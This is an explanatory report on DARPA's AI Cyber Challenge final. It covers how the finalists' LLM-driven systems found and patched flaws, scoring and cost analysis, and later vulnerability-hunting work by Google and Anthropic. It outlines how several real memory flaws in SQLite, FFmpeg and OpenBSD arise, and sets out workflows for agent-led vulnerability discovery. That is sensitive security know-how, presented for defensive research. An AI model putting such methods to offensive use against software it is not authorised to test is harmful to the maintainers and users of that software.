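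RoboDuck collected possible flaws from Infer, fuzzer crashes and models that read the code. Some models read one function at a time, while others read several related files together and could find flaws involving more than one function. This produced a huge number of false alarms. Theori estimates that, by its own standards, about 99.9% of Infer's reports were wrong.

The system filtered the reports in two stages. It first asked a model whether each report was likely to be real and scored the report by the probability the model assigned to its answer, at about $0.001 per report. An agent then investigated the top-scoring 20%, or as many as the budget allowed, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, scoring would cost about $10 and investigating the top 2,000 about $1,000, compared with $5,000 to investigate them all.

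For each candidate that survived, RoboDuck ran three agents at the same time, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. As soon as one produced a working PoV, the system stopped the other two. Running the agents in parallel cost more but saved time.

Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains how the team kept its agents focused. The main agent handed some jobs to helper agents, such as answering questions about the code, debugging a failed input or writing a Python function that puts data into the format the harness requires. It received only their conclusions, so its limited working memory did not fill up with details. Theori also did not give the agents general access to the command line. Searching the Linux code for "main" could return nine megabytes of text, so the team's own search tool returned an error asking for a narrower search when there were too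 many results.

RoboDuck started writing a patch before it had a PoV. Once it found a PoV, it tested the patch and started again if the program still crashed. In a practice round, for example, RoboDuck found a second SQLite flaw. Its first patch was incomplete, so it wrote another with the PoV available as a test.

### The other four systems

FuzzingBrain had a simple structure but 23 strategies for using models, ten for proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) and thirteen for patches. Each strategy was a separate Python script, and the scripts ran in parallel across about 100 machines. If one company's model failed to respond, the system sent the request to the next model on a list. AI tools wrote over 90% of the system's code, which helped one of the smallest teams build a complete system.

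Shellphish's Artiphishell had 53 components that covered more techniques than any other finalist's system. It used models to add notes to the code marking which changes in a program's state the fuzzer should explore. It combined weighted votes from several tools and models to decide which suspicious code to investigate.

BugBuster used simple, stable tools and simplified the academic methods it adopted. Its single patching agent ran in 16 configurations, which varied how random the model's answers were and what information the model received. Trail of Bits admired BugBuster's "super patches", each of which tried to fix several seemingly unrelated flaws.

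The Lacrosse team updated a system it had first built almost ten years earlier. It ran between 300 and 500 fuzzing agents under a central scheduler. For patches, it tried cheaper models first and moved to more expensive ones if they failed.

Virtualization Review's *AIxCC Find and Fix Flaws in Software Automatically* (2025) lists the favourite models of Trail of Bits and Theori. Kim and colleagues name several models in Atlantis. Zhang and colleagues give only the model families for the other four systems, so the table is less specific about those.

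| System | Main way of finding flaws | Patching | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Several fuzzers and model-led tools side by side | Eight different agents | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, custom Llama |
| Buttercup | Standard fuzzers with model-written inputs | Agents in a mostly fixed order | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini |
| RoboDuck | Agents that investigate bug candidates | Agent with a helper that answers code questions | o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4 |
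| FuzzingBrain | Ten model-led strategies | Thirteen model-led strategies | Claude, GPT, Gemini |
| Artiphishell | Fuzzing and agents, with many supporting tools | One agent-based patcher and one single-attempt patcher | Claude, GPT |
| BugBuster | Fuzzing | One agent in 16 configurations | GPT, Claude, Gemini |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzing | One workflow that moves to costlier models | GPT, Claude, Gemini |

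### What the models added

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the final's known flaws to see what fuzzing could find alone. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness, and repeated the test three times. Together, the finalists had found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of the difference, since few teams had made other major improvements to their fuzzers. But they did not test the systems with the models removed, and the fuzzer might have found some of the 22 with a longer run or better seeds.

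Triggering some of these flaws required inputs in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF containing a form. A model could work out the format from the source code and write a program to produce valid files.

Other flaws were behind logical conditions that random changes rarely satisfy. For example, a program that unpacks archives might reject any filename that points outside the target folder, but check the name before decoding it. A name encoded to hide its destination would pass the check, then point outside the folder once decoded. A fuzzer is unlikely to generate such a name, but a model can detect from the code that the check comes too early.

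Models were especially good at reasoning from a change to the code, and 15 of the 22 flaws came from delta scans. In one of Theori's tests, an agent read a change to Nginx that introduced three flaws and identified all three with no false alarms. Theori required the agent to describe how an input could trigger each flaw, which discouraged it from reporting harmless code. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug had fuzzers that could target particular parts of a program, but these found no delta-scan flaws that the other teams missed.

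In a practice round, the organisers hid a backdoor in FreeRDP among meaningless comments and expected it to be hard for systems to understand. A model in RoboDuck recognised it from the code. An agent then confirmed the report and worked out the conditions for reaching the backdoor, for about $0.80. Another agent triggered it.

### Where conventional tools were still needed

A model's report of a flaw was a guess until the system built the program and ran it on an input. Even RoboDuck, which could write PoVs without fuzzing, depended on compilers, sanitizers and debuggers. Fuzzers also remained an efficient way to try huge numbers of inputs, including variations on inputs that a model had got nearly right.

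Team Atlanta had hoped to use existing analysis tools as they were, but found that even leading ones could not handle such large programs without a lot of extra work. One of these tools was SymCC, which performs concolic execution: it follows a program as it runs and calculates what input would make the program take a different path. Atlantis was the only system among the finalists' to use concolic execution.

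Both the models and the fuzzer failed on some flaws. Two in curl, a program for transferring data, required inputs that had gone through several mathematical steps, in one case AES encryption followed by Base64 text encoding. The models made small errors that accumulated across the steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving models conventional tools to check their work as they go.

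## What did the results show?

The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the final's 63 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, nearly 40 systems together found 22 of 59 and patched 15. The finalists' systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place.

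### The totals and a correction

At the award ceremony, Carney compared the two rounds (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, 2025). The table uses those figures, except for the final's total, where it uses DARPA's later correction.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
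| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Press reports from the first days give lower percentages for the final because DARPA had announced 70 synthetic vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery and patching*, for example, reported that the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. The competition's administrator then reviewed the total and cut it to 63. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the percentages rose to 86% and 68%. DARPA's own podcast still used 70 in late September 2025.

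DARPA gave no reason for the change. The most likely reason is that the first count covered all 53 challenges, including the five that had no harnesses and earned no points. Carney's slides list the figure of 70 alongside 53 challenges from 28 projects, while the 63 flaws come from the 48 scored challenges and their 24 projects.

DARPA's corrected statement also loosely describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities that the systems identified. The 43 flaws they patched were 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 they found. At the semifinal, the systems patched 15 of the 22 flaws they found, which also happens to be 68%.

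These totals combine the results of every system, and no single system found all 54. The contest accepted Team Atlanta's PoVs for 43 flaws, probably including some real ones, and its patches for 31. Trail of Bits found 28 and patched 19.

The jump from 37% to 86% also has several causes besides better language models. The finalists had a year and $2 million each to improve their systems, as well as much larger computing budgets. They could patch flaws that they had not proved. The organisers also deliberately made some of the final's flaws easy to find. On the other hand, nearly 40 systems contributed to the semifinal's total, and only seven to the final's. The totals don't show how much each of these factors mattered.

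### How many real flaws?

In August 2025 DARPA announced that the finalists had found 18 zero-days, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and had patched 11, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 zero-days, ten in C and 15 in Java, across ten projects, and counted 12 as patched. Every team found at least one zero-day.

DARPA published its count before anyone had finished checking the flaws and reporting them to maintainers, and Carney's slides listed further information as pending. The higher figure is the better one to cite because it came after months of checking and Zhang and colleagues list each flaw.

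A third figure comes from *Hack to the Future*, by Helen Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), an open-source security organisation that helped to get the flaws reported and fixed. Woeste writes that the finalists produced 27 candidates and that engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all of them. She does not match the 27 to the 25, but some of the candidates turned out not to be new or not to be security problems. OSS-Fuzz had already found one, which the affected project hadn't fixed. Maintainers had fixed others by the time the engineers got to them, possibly because teams had sent the projects new harnesses that led to the same bugs.

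Other findings failed because the projects would not regard them as security flaws. Apache POI, a Java library that reads Microsoft Office files, warns its users to expect any type of exception, or run-time error, when it processes a document. Its maintainers would therefore not treat an exception triggered by a system as a vulnerability. Woeste suggests that future systems should read a project's documentation and drop such findings themselves.

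Most of the zero-days also look fairly mild. Only two of the 25 were buffer overflows like the one in the wristband program. Most of the 15 Java flaws made a program run out of memory or nest its function calls too deeply, which can stop the program but does not normally let an attacker take it over. Finding any of them was still a success, because nobody had planted them and the systems had no indication of where they might be.

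Three of the 11 patches in DARPA's count came from a system that had no proof of vulnerability (PoV) for the flaws. Team Atlanta credits these patches to Theori.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that, by March 2026, finalists pursuing DARPA's follow-up prizes had found 83 more real flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. They used modified versions of their competition systems. The original versions had to find planted flaws and send data to a scoring program, while real work required handling a wider range of inputs and writing reports that people could read.

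### What did $152 pay for?

In its announcement, DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and said this was a fraction of the cost of traditional methods. In the podcast, Kathleen Fisher gave the figure as $152 per successful task and called it "super, super cheap" compared with a person's time.

Carney's slides define a success as a proof of vulnerability (PoV), a patch, a SARIF assessment or a bundle. A correct one-word verdict on someone else's report therefore counted as one success, the same as a patch. A system that proved a flaw, patched it and bundled the proof with the patch had three successes for one fixed vulnerability.

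Even with this broad definition, the $152 average is hard to reproduce. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on computing. At $152 each, that total would mean about 2,360 successes. But the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report imply only about 430 correct submissions (roughly 200 PoVs, 100 patches, 40 SARIF assessments and 90 bundles), which would make the average about $830.

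The most likely explanation is that DARPA included duplicates. The rules allowed any number of working inputs for the same flaw, and Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 for one flaw. If DARPA counted each of those as a success, Lacrosse's duplicates lowered the average considerably.

Fixing a vulnerability cost much more. Theori had the lowest cost of any team, spending $31,800 for about 20 accepted patches, or $1,600 per patch. Trail of Bits spent about $2,100 per accepted patch, Team Atlanta $3,300 and 42-b3yond-6ug $13,300. These figures include all of a team's spending, even on searching code that contained no flaws. That is reasonable, because a real user would have to pay for the search too.

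The whole $359,000 divided by the 43 synthetic flaws the teams patched is about $8,300 per flaw, but this is too high for most purposes because seven systems were searching the same code. None of the figures includes the cost of the labor to build the systems, write the harnesses, or review the patches.

DARPA compared its $152 figure with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, which it said range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is weak because a bounty usually buys a real flaw that the company did not know about, and the price rises with the damage an attacker could do. Most of the contest's successes involved planted flaws, and triggering a crash was enough to count. A bounty also doesn't reflect the full cost of finding a flaw, since the company pays nothing for the weeks in which a researcher finds nothing, whereas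 the teams paid for every hour their systems ran.

DARPA's follow-up programme offers a closer comparison. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agency paid $830,000 in prizes for work that found 83 real vulnerabilities, an average of $10,000 each. That average is also what was paid rather than what the work cost, and it covered dealing with maintainers, but it is well within the usual range of bounties. The systems may still be cheaper than human experts. Showing that would require testing both on the same real software and counting the confirmed flaws each fixed.

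### How the teams scored

The table breaks down each team's score by type of submission, using data from Zhang and colleagues. The four category scores already include the penalty, so they add up to the final score, apart from rounding.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Lost to penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
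| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Excluding Lacrosse, the teams' scores varied much more for repairing flaws than for finding them. The best PoV score was less than twice the worst, while Team Atlanta's patch score was 12 times that of 42-b3yond-6ug. The final ranking matched the ranking by patch score, except that Trail of Bits and Theori, whose patch scores were less than a point apart, swapped places. The scoring therefore rewarded repair above all, as the organisers had intended.

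Bundles widened the gaps between teams' scores. Most bundles required a good patch, so each successful repair earned points twice. Teams had little trouble linking the findings. Of the 99 bundles, 91 were correct, and seven of the eight failures happened because the patch did not work.

The SARIF results depended mostly on how willing a team was to guess. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain called a report true only if they had evidence such as a matching PoV, and they had no way to call a report false. Trail of Bits submitted only one verdict, and Team Atlanta wrongly matched its PoVs to two false reports. 42-b3yond-6ug had a model judge all 13 reports and got the best result, with ten right, but the category was worth less than 10 points to any team.

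### Crashes and other breakdowns

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Team Atlanta was already ahead late in the second phase, but it built most of its lead later, when its closest rivals had stopped working. Trail of Bits' Buttercup scored almost nothing after the third phase, and Theori's RoboDuck scored almost nothing after the fourth. The organisers' logs show no activity from either system after those phases.

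The timing made these failures more damaging. All but one of the Java flaws came in the first two phases, and a plain fuzzer could not find most of them. The later phases contained many Wireshark flaws that a fuzzer could find, so a system that was still running could score those points with fairly ordinary methods.

Lacrosse crashed when it ran out of resources, after producing its 1,200 inputs for a single flaw.

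A fault in one component did similar damage to 42-b3yond-6ug. Its system, BugBuster, had PoVs accepted for about 41 flaws, the second most of any system and only two fewer than Team Atlanta's Atlantis. But because of a bug in the component that submitted patches, only four of its patches counted, three of which were correct, and the team came sixth.

Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, also had breakdowns. It was unavailable for every challenge that used POI, which contained seven of the 23 Java flaws, but the team still had the highest Java score.

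Zhang and colleagues also looked at flaws that a plain fuzzer could trigger but that finalists missed, and mostly found practical obstacles:

- Wireshark has 47 harnesses of about 455 megabytes each, and some systems ran out of disk space or memory when they built them.
- The PDFBox challenges downloaded their own copy of the Java fuzzer, which bypassed the tools that the teams had installed.
- One flaw in systemd crashed the program only the second time that it processed the input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once, saw no crash and threw away a valid PoV.
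- The flaw in the video decoder dav1d was an arithmetic overflow that the most common sanitizer does not detect. Only Buttercup used the right one.

These problems have little to do with whether a language model understands code. An engineer would notice a full disk and fix it in minutes, but the rules did not let anyone intervene during the round.

### Why Theori came third

Before the accuracy multiplier was applied, Theori was in second place with 227.0 points, and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, which put Trail of Bits in second place by 8.7 points. Second prize was $1.5 million more than third.

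Theori's inaccurate submissions were mostly patches. Of the 63 patches that counted towards its accuracy, about 20 were correct. Fuzzing Brain had a similar problem, with about 14 correct patches out of 60. For both teams, the errors came in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the systems were writing patches in parallel and not checking well enough for duplicates.

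Theori's penalty was mild considering how many errors it made. Carney's slides give its overall accuracy as 44.4%, against 91.3% for Team Atlanta. Team Atlanta put both figures into the formula and got a multiplier of about 0.90 for Theori, a loss of nearly 10%, and 0.9999 for itself. Theori actually lost 7.2%, because the multiplier applied to each challenge separately.

Trail of Bits wrote soon after the contest that its accurate bundles had probably decided second place. The score breakdown partly supports this, since the 19 bundles from its system, Buttercup, were all correct and earned 15 points more than Theori's. But without the penalty, Theori would have finished ahead despite that deficit. Both systems also stopped with at least three phases left, and either could have gained far more than the 8.7 points that separated them by staying online.

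By contrast, all 11 of Shellphish's counted patches were correct, and it lost only 0.1 points to the penalty, the least of any team. It finished fifth because a few correct patches were worth much less than a larger number of mostly correct ones, such as Team Atlanta's 37 counted patches, which were 84% accurate.

### Running simple tools on the same flaws

These breakdowns make it hard to tell from the scores how difficult the flaws were. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried simple tools on all 63 under laboratory conditions. In the fuzzing test described earlier, a plain fuzzer found 34 of them, counting a flaw if any of the three runs triggered it. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The Java programs often took input in complicated formats such as XML, and many of their flaws were endless loops or excessive memory use, which fuzzers handle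 badly.

For patching, they used two agents. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with no special training in security for this task. MultiRetrieval is one of the simpler patching agents from Atlantis. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than the best ones available to the finalists. The researchers ran each agent three times on every flaw, giving it a working PoV and the sanitizer's report, and counted the flaw as patched if any run succeeded.

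Two reviewers then read the patches that had passed the automatic checks.

| | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Reviewers rejected | Flaws correctly patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

The rejected patches were semantically incorrect. When a flaw made a program loop forever, for example, agents often capped the number of repetitions instead of correcting the faulty condition. One patch for the image library libavif stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A patch for shadowsocks-libev added an instruction that made part of the encoding code unreachable. In Wireshark, agents relied on the length stated in a network packet because they failed to identify which of two length values the program had already checked.

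Without the reviewers, Claude Code would seem to have repaired 84% of the flaws and MultiRetrieval 90%, both well above the seven finalists' combined 68%. Claims about automatic repair therefore depend heavily on who checked the patches and how.

Zhang and colleagues say that the better finalists made fewer such mistakes, citing patch accuracy in the contest: 16% of Team Atlanta's counted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were inaccurate, compared with 38% and 46% for the simple agents. The difference may be real, since the accurate teams tested each patch against several PoVs or had a model review it. But the contest's figures measure something different, because they include surplus patches and patches that failed to stop a crash, which the laboratory's automatic checks had already removed. They also don't come from the two-person review used in the laboratory. The finalists' true rate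 of semantically incorrect patches could therefore be higher or lower than 16% to 21%.

Running the models cost about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, or roughly $4 and $7 per correct patch. Reading the patches took two weeks of a person's working time. Once somebody has a PoV, a model can write a patch very cheaply, and most of the expense is in finding the flaw and checking the repair.

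The tests gave the simple tools several advantages. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to reach a flaw, while a finalist might have had to divide its computers among 50. The agents received a PoV for every flaw, including those that no finalist had triggered. Neither tool had to sort duplicates, manage a budget or keep running for six days.

With those advantages, the two agents together correctly patched 36 flaws, including nine that no finalist patched. The finalists patched 16 that neither agent could. MultiRetrieval patched one of those nine in the laboratory but not as part of Atlantis. Team Atlanta had limited its patchers to 30 minutes per flaw so that Atlantis could handle dozens of challenges at once, and building Wireshark used up most of that time.

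Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied such simple methods would have finished in the top three. This is an estimate, because nobody tested such a system in the contest, and making it reliable would have been most of the work. It is still plausible, because the second- and third-place teams were inactive for much of the final.

### What nobody solved

The finalists missed nine of the 63 synthetic flaws. The fuzzer found 34 and the finalists found 22 that it missed, but neither found the other seven. Those seven included the two curl flaws described earlier, which required inputs that had gone through several mathematical steps.

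In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, six flaws could be reached through the same harness. Four made the program run for too long and two made it run out of memory. Some were so easy to trigger that the fuzzer kept hitting them and never reached the flaws deeper in the code. The timeouts also looked alike, so a system could not easily tell whether it had found one flaw or several. A human would probably fix the first flaw in a private copy and continue from there, but none of the systems tried this.

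As a result, nobody patched four of the PDFBox flaws. Several teams did find the POI flaws, but Zhang and colleagues report that no team successfully repaired any of the seven. The simple agents, when given a PoV, repaired only three.

Unrepaired flaws in these two libraries alone made up about half of the 23 Java flaws, while about a quarter of the 40 C flaws went unrepaired by any finalist. This is hard to reconcile with DARPA's statement that the teams had similar success in both languages. The teams' Java results had still improved a great deal since the semifinal, where DARPA counted 11 patches for C and four for Java.

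Eleven flaws remained that neither the finalists nor the simple agents patched correctly. Zhang and colleagues discuss seven of them, all in Java. Four were infinite loops. The others were an integer overflow, a text-matching rule that took an extremely long time on certain inputs, and a backdoor that crashed the Java system itself. A program that hangs doesn't produce the detailed crash report that the patching agents relied on, so they had little information about where the mistake was. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the agents specialised tools for particular kinds of flaw, such as existing software that repairs slow text-matching rules.

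### What the ranking measures

The ranking is a poor measure of the language models' skill. All seven teams, from first place to last, used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Teams chose different versions and spent different amounts, but those differences do not explain why Buttercup stopped submitting after the third phase or why BugBuster could not submit its patches.

The pooled results are better evidence that the language models helped than the difference between fourth and fifth place. In particular, the finalists found 22 flaws that the plain fuzzer missed. Fuzzing Brain added almost nothing to ordinary fuzzing except language models and still found several of those flaws, although this was not a controlled test.

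The Java scores are the fairest comparison of the systems' technical ability, since nearly all the Java flaws came while most systems were still running. Team Atlanta led with 122.1 points and Theori was close behind with 106.3, while Trail of Bits had 63.8. Theori also had the highest Java score for finding flaws. On this evidence, its agents were among the best in the contest, and it finished third because of a crash and a risky approach to submitting patches. Even the Java comparison is imperfect, though, because Team Atlanta was absent from the POI challenges.

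The overall ranking mostly reflects engineering, then strategy. Zhang and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, naming stability and accuracy as the deciding factors. They are not neutral, since they include members of Team Atlanta, which won, as well as other finalists and Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the contest. But the winners had little reason to play down their own technology, which makes the finding that much of their lead came from rivals' failures more credible. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the logs are incomplete and that it is usually impossible to say why a particular system missed a particular flaw.

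Reliability is worth measuring because a maintainer who leaves a system running over a weekend needs it to still be running on Monday. However, a crash in one week is weak evidence of how reliable a system will be later, because the team can fix the fault and try again. Carney made a similar point on DARPA's podcast, saying that the scoreboard accurately recorded the competition but not what the teams could do.

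Later work supports this. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* reports 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects since the contest, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of them. Woeste credits Team Atlanta with 25 flaws across 16 projects, and 42-b3yond-6ug, which came sixth, with 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other projects. These counts don't follow the contest ranking, but they aren't a new ranking, because the teams chose their own targets and put in different amounts of effort.

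## What did the AI companies contribute, and what have they built since?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their language models, or $50,000 per finalist. Microsoft gave cloud computing credits for the semifinal and lent the contest its security experts. None of the companies competed, but they have since searched for vulnerabilities themselves, often in the same open-source projects as the contest. In October 2026 OpenAI's system found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

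### Credits and advice

The $350,000 donations from the three companies gave each finalist a total of $150,000 to build and test its system before the final. Teams had received much less for the semifinal. DARPA mentions $5,000 in model credits per team, but doesn't make clear whether each company gave that amount or all three gave it jointly. Microsoft added credits for Azure, its cloud computing service.

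The three companies also gave the teams technical support. Microsoft and OpenSSF advised both the organisers and the contestants throughout.

The donations were for development and were separate from the teams' model budgets for the scored round. During that round's six days of competition, each team could spend up to $50,000 on models from all companies combined. The seven teams' budgets also add up to $350,000, so they are easy to confuse with the donations.

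No team came close to the limit. Team Atlanta spent the most on models, $29,400, and Lacrosse spent about $600. The limit may still have affected the results, because teams had designed their systems to ration model use.

The companies' donations for the final were worth $1.05 million, a modest sum compared with the $29.5 million in prizes, and credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. Access to the models mattered more, since all seven systems depended on them.

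### Whose models did the teams use?

About 94% of the teams' model spending in the scored round went to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Zhang and colleagues. Their figures for each team, in thousands of dollars, show that the spending was uneven.

| Team | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 20.0 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 20.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Theori | 3.1 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
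| Fuzzing Brain | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Shellphish | 2.6 | 0.4 | – |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 0.7 | 0.4 | – |
| Lacrosse | 0.3 | 0.4 | under 0.1 |

Anthropic received roughly 69% of the teams' spending on models, OpenAI 25% and Google 6%. But nearly three quarters of Anthropic's share came from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits. The other five teams split their spending almost evenly between Anthropic and OpenAI. Spending is also a poor measure of which models worked best, because a more expensive model takes a larger share of the budget for the same work.

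Teams that spent more on models tended to score higher. The order by spending matched the order by score except for Theori and Fuzzing Brain. Spending more wouldn't necessarily have raised a team's score, since a system that keeps running also keeps adding to its model costs.

The contest did little to encourage the use of open models, which anyone can download and run. Two teams each trained one, but only Team Atlanta used its model in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that the companies' models were the safer choice because training was expensive and uncertain and suitable data was hard to get. The free credits probably strengthened that preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest add a separate track for open models, which could be cheaper for maintainers and easier for them to adapt.

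### How a contest bug led Google to SQLite

The contest's best-documented influence on a company's own research was at Google, and it began with the SQLite flaw that Team Atlanta's system found in the semifinal. Google had already published Naptime, a set of tools that let a language model investigate software much as a human researcher would, in June 2024. Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days.

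The Big Sleep team had been testing its agent on small programs with known flaws. Google Project Zero wrote that Team Atlanta's discovery inspired the Big Sleep team to look for a more serious flaw in SQLite.

The team used variant analysis, which starts from one bug and looks for similar ones. Attackers often do this by hand, because programmers who fix a mistake in one place may leave the same mistake elsewhere. The team collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones. It then gave the agent each change, with the programmer's description, and asked whether the current code still contained related problems. This resembles a delta scan, but the flaw did not have to come from the change itself.

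The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite plans its searches. The agent flagged a possible mistake nearby and ran a test, which failed because it needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite didn't have. The agent then replaced the extension with a built-in feature that generates a series of numbers. Its next test crashed the program, but the cause was a slightly different bug from the one it had been looking for. The agent's explanations had been vague until then, but after the crash it described the cause accurately.

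SQLite numbers the columns of a table and uses −1 for a row's built-in ID, which isn't an ordinary column. Without allowing for this, one function subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a short list, so −1 became −2 and the function wrote to memory before the start of the list. This damaged an address the program was about to use, and an attacker could probably exploit the damage. A one-line database query could trigger the flaw.

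The Big Sleep team reported the flaw in early October 2024. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Atlantis had found its SQLite flaw about two months earlier, but had shown only that the flaw could crash the program.

### Could a fuzzer have found it?

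Programmers had fuzzed SQLite for years without finding the flaw, partly because the OSS-Fuzz harness left out the number-series feature and another harness contained an older version of the function that did not have the flaw.

The Big Sleep team therefore ran its own test with AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the same program it had given the agent, using starting inputs that contained the necessary keywords. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the flaw. The team also tried making the task easier, for instance by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, but it seemed that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an input very close to the one that caused the crash.

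The amount of fuzzing was reasonable for a test of this kind. Zhang and colleagues later allowed up to 96 CPU-hours per harness in each run of their fuzzing test. But the Big Sleep team acknowledged that AFL was not the best tool for fuzzing SQLite, because SQLite rejects most random changes to a query as invalid. The team called its results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

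The test therefore shows that the agent found something a standard fuzzer missed, but not that agents were better than fuzzers in general. Team Atlanta's discovery in the contest gave Google a target, but Google had already started the project and had its own reasons for choosing the method.

### Google's later work

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that Google believed only attackers knew about. The following month Google announced a first batch of 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The agent had found and reproduced each one without human help, and an expert had checked the reports before Google sent them.

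Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent for repairing code, in October 2025. It had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. CodeMender uses debuggers, fuzzers and other conventional tools to find the cause of a flaw. It then writes a patch and has a model compare the old and new code for unintended changes. People reviewed every patch before Google sent it to a project.

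CodeMender can also rewrite code to prevent whole classes of flaws. Attackers exploited a buffer overflow in the image library libwebp in 2023. CodeMender added notes to the library's code that make the compiler insert length checks. With such checks, the wristband program would stop safely when given a name that was too long, even if its programmer had forgotten to check the length.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

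Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to find and fix flaws in important software. It uses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company at first gave only to selected partners and open-source developers. Its search method is much simpler than the finalists' systems, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain:

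1. Put the program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet access.
2. Ask the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads data from the internet might get a 5.
3. Start a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated, and tell it in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability.
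4. Let the agent read the code, run the program to test its ideas, and write a report with an input that demonstrates the flaw.
5. Ask another agent whether the report is real and important.
6. Have security professionals check the most serious reports before sending them to maintainers.

Shellphish's system had 53 components, while Anthropic's method uses one general-purpose coding agent and a few instructions. Zhang and colleagues expected stronger models to make such simpler systems possible, but thought conventional tools would remain useful because models still give fabricated or inconsistent answers.

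Anthropic's work supports both points. Its researchers focused on memory flaws partly because a sanitizer can confirm them. They had earlier used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find and report 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that programmers had fuzzed heavily. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a few slices per frame, but an attacker could make a frame with so many that one got the number 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat a nonexistent part of the picture as belonging to that slice, and write outside its memory. The mistake is much like the one in SQLite, which also failed to handle a number with a special meaning.

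Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was more serious, because it let an attacker crash a machine over the network. It came from two mistakes that did little harm separately. OpenBSD didn't check the start of a range of data that the other computer reported receiving. A later comparison also went wrong for extreme values, so an attacker could choose a start that OpenBSD treated as both below one limit and above a higher one. OpenBSD then tried to write to an address that didn't exist.

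The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost nearly $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

At launch, Anthropic had thousands more findings that it rated as high or critical severity. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports, matching the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of them and coming within one level in 98%. This is good evidence that the model can rank its findings, but it doesn't show what share of all its reports were real, because Anthropic had filtered them before the review.

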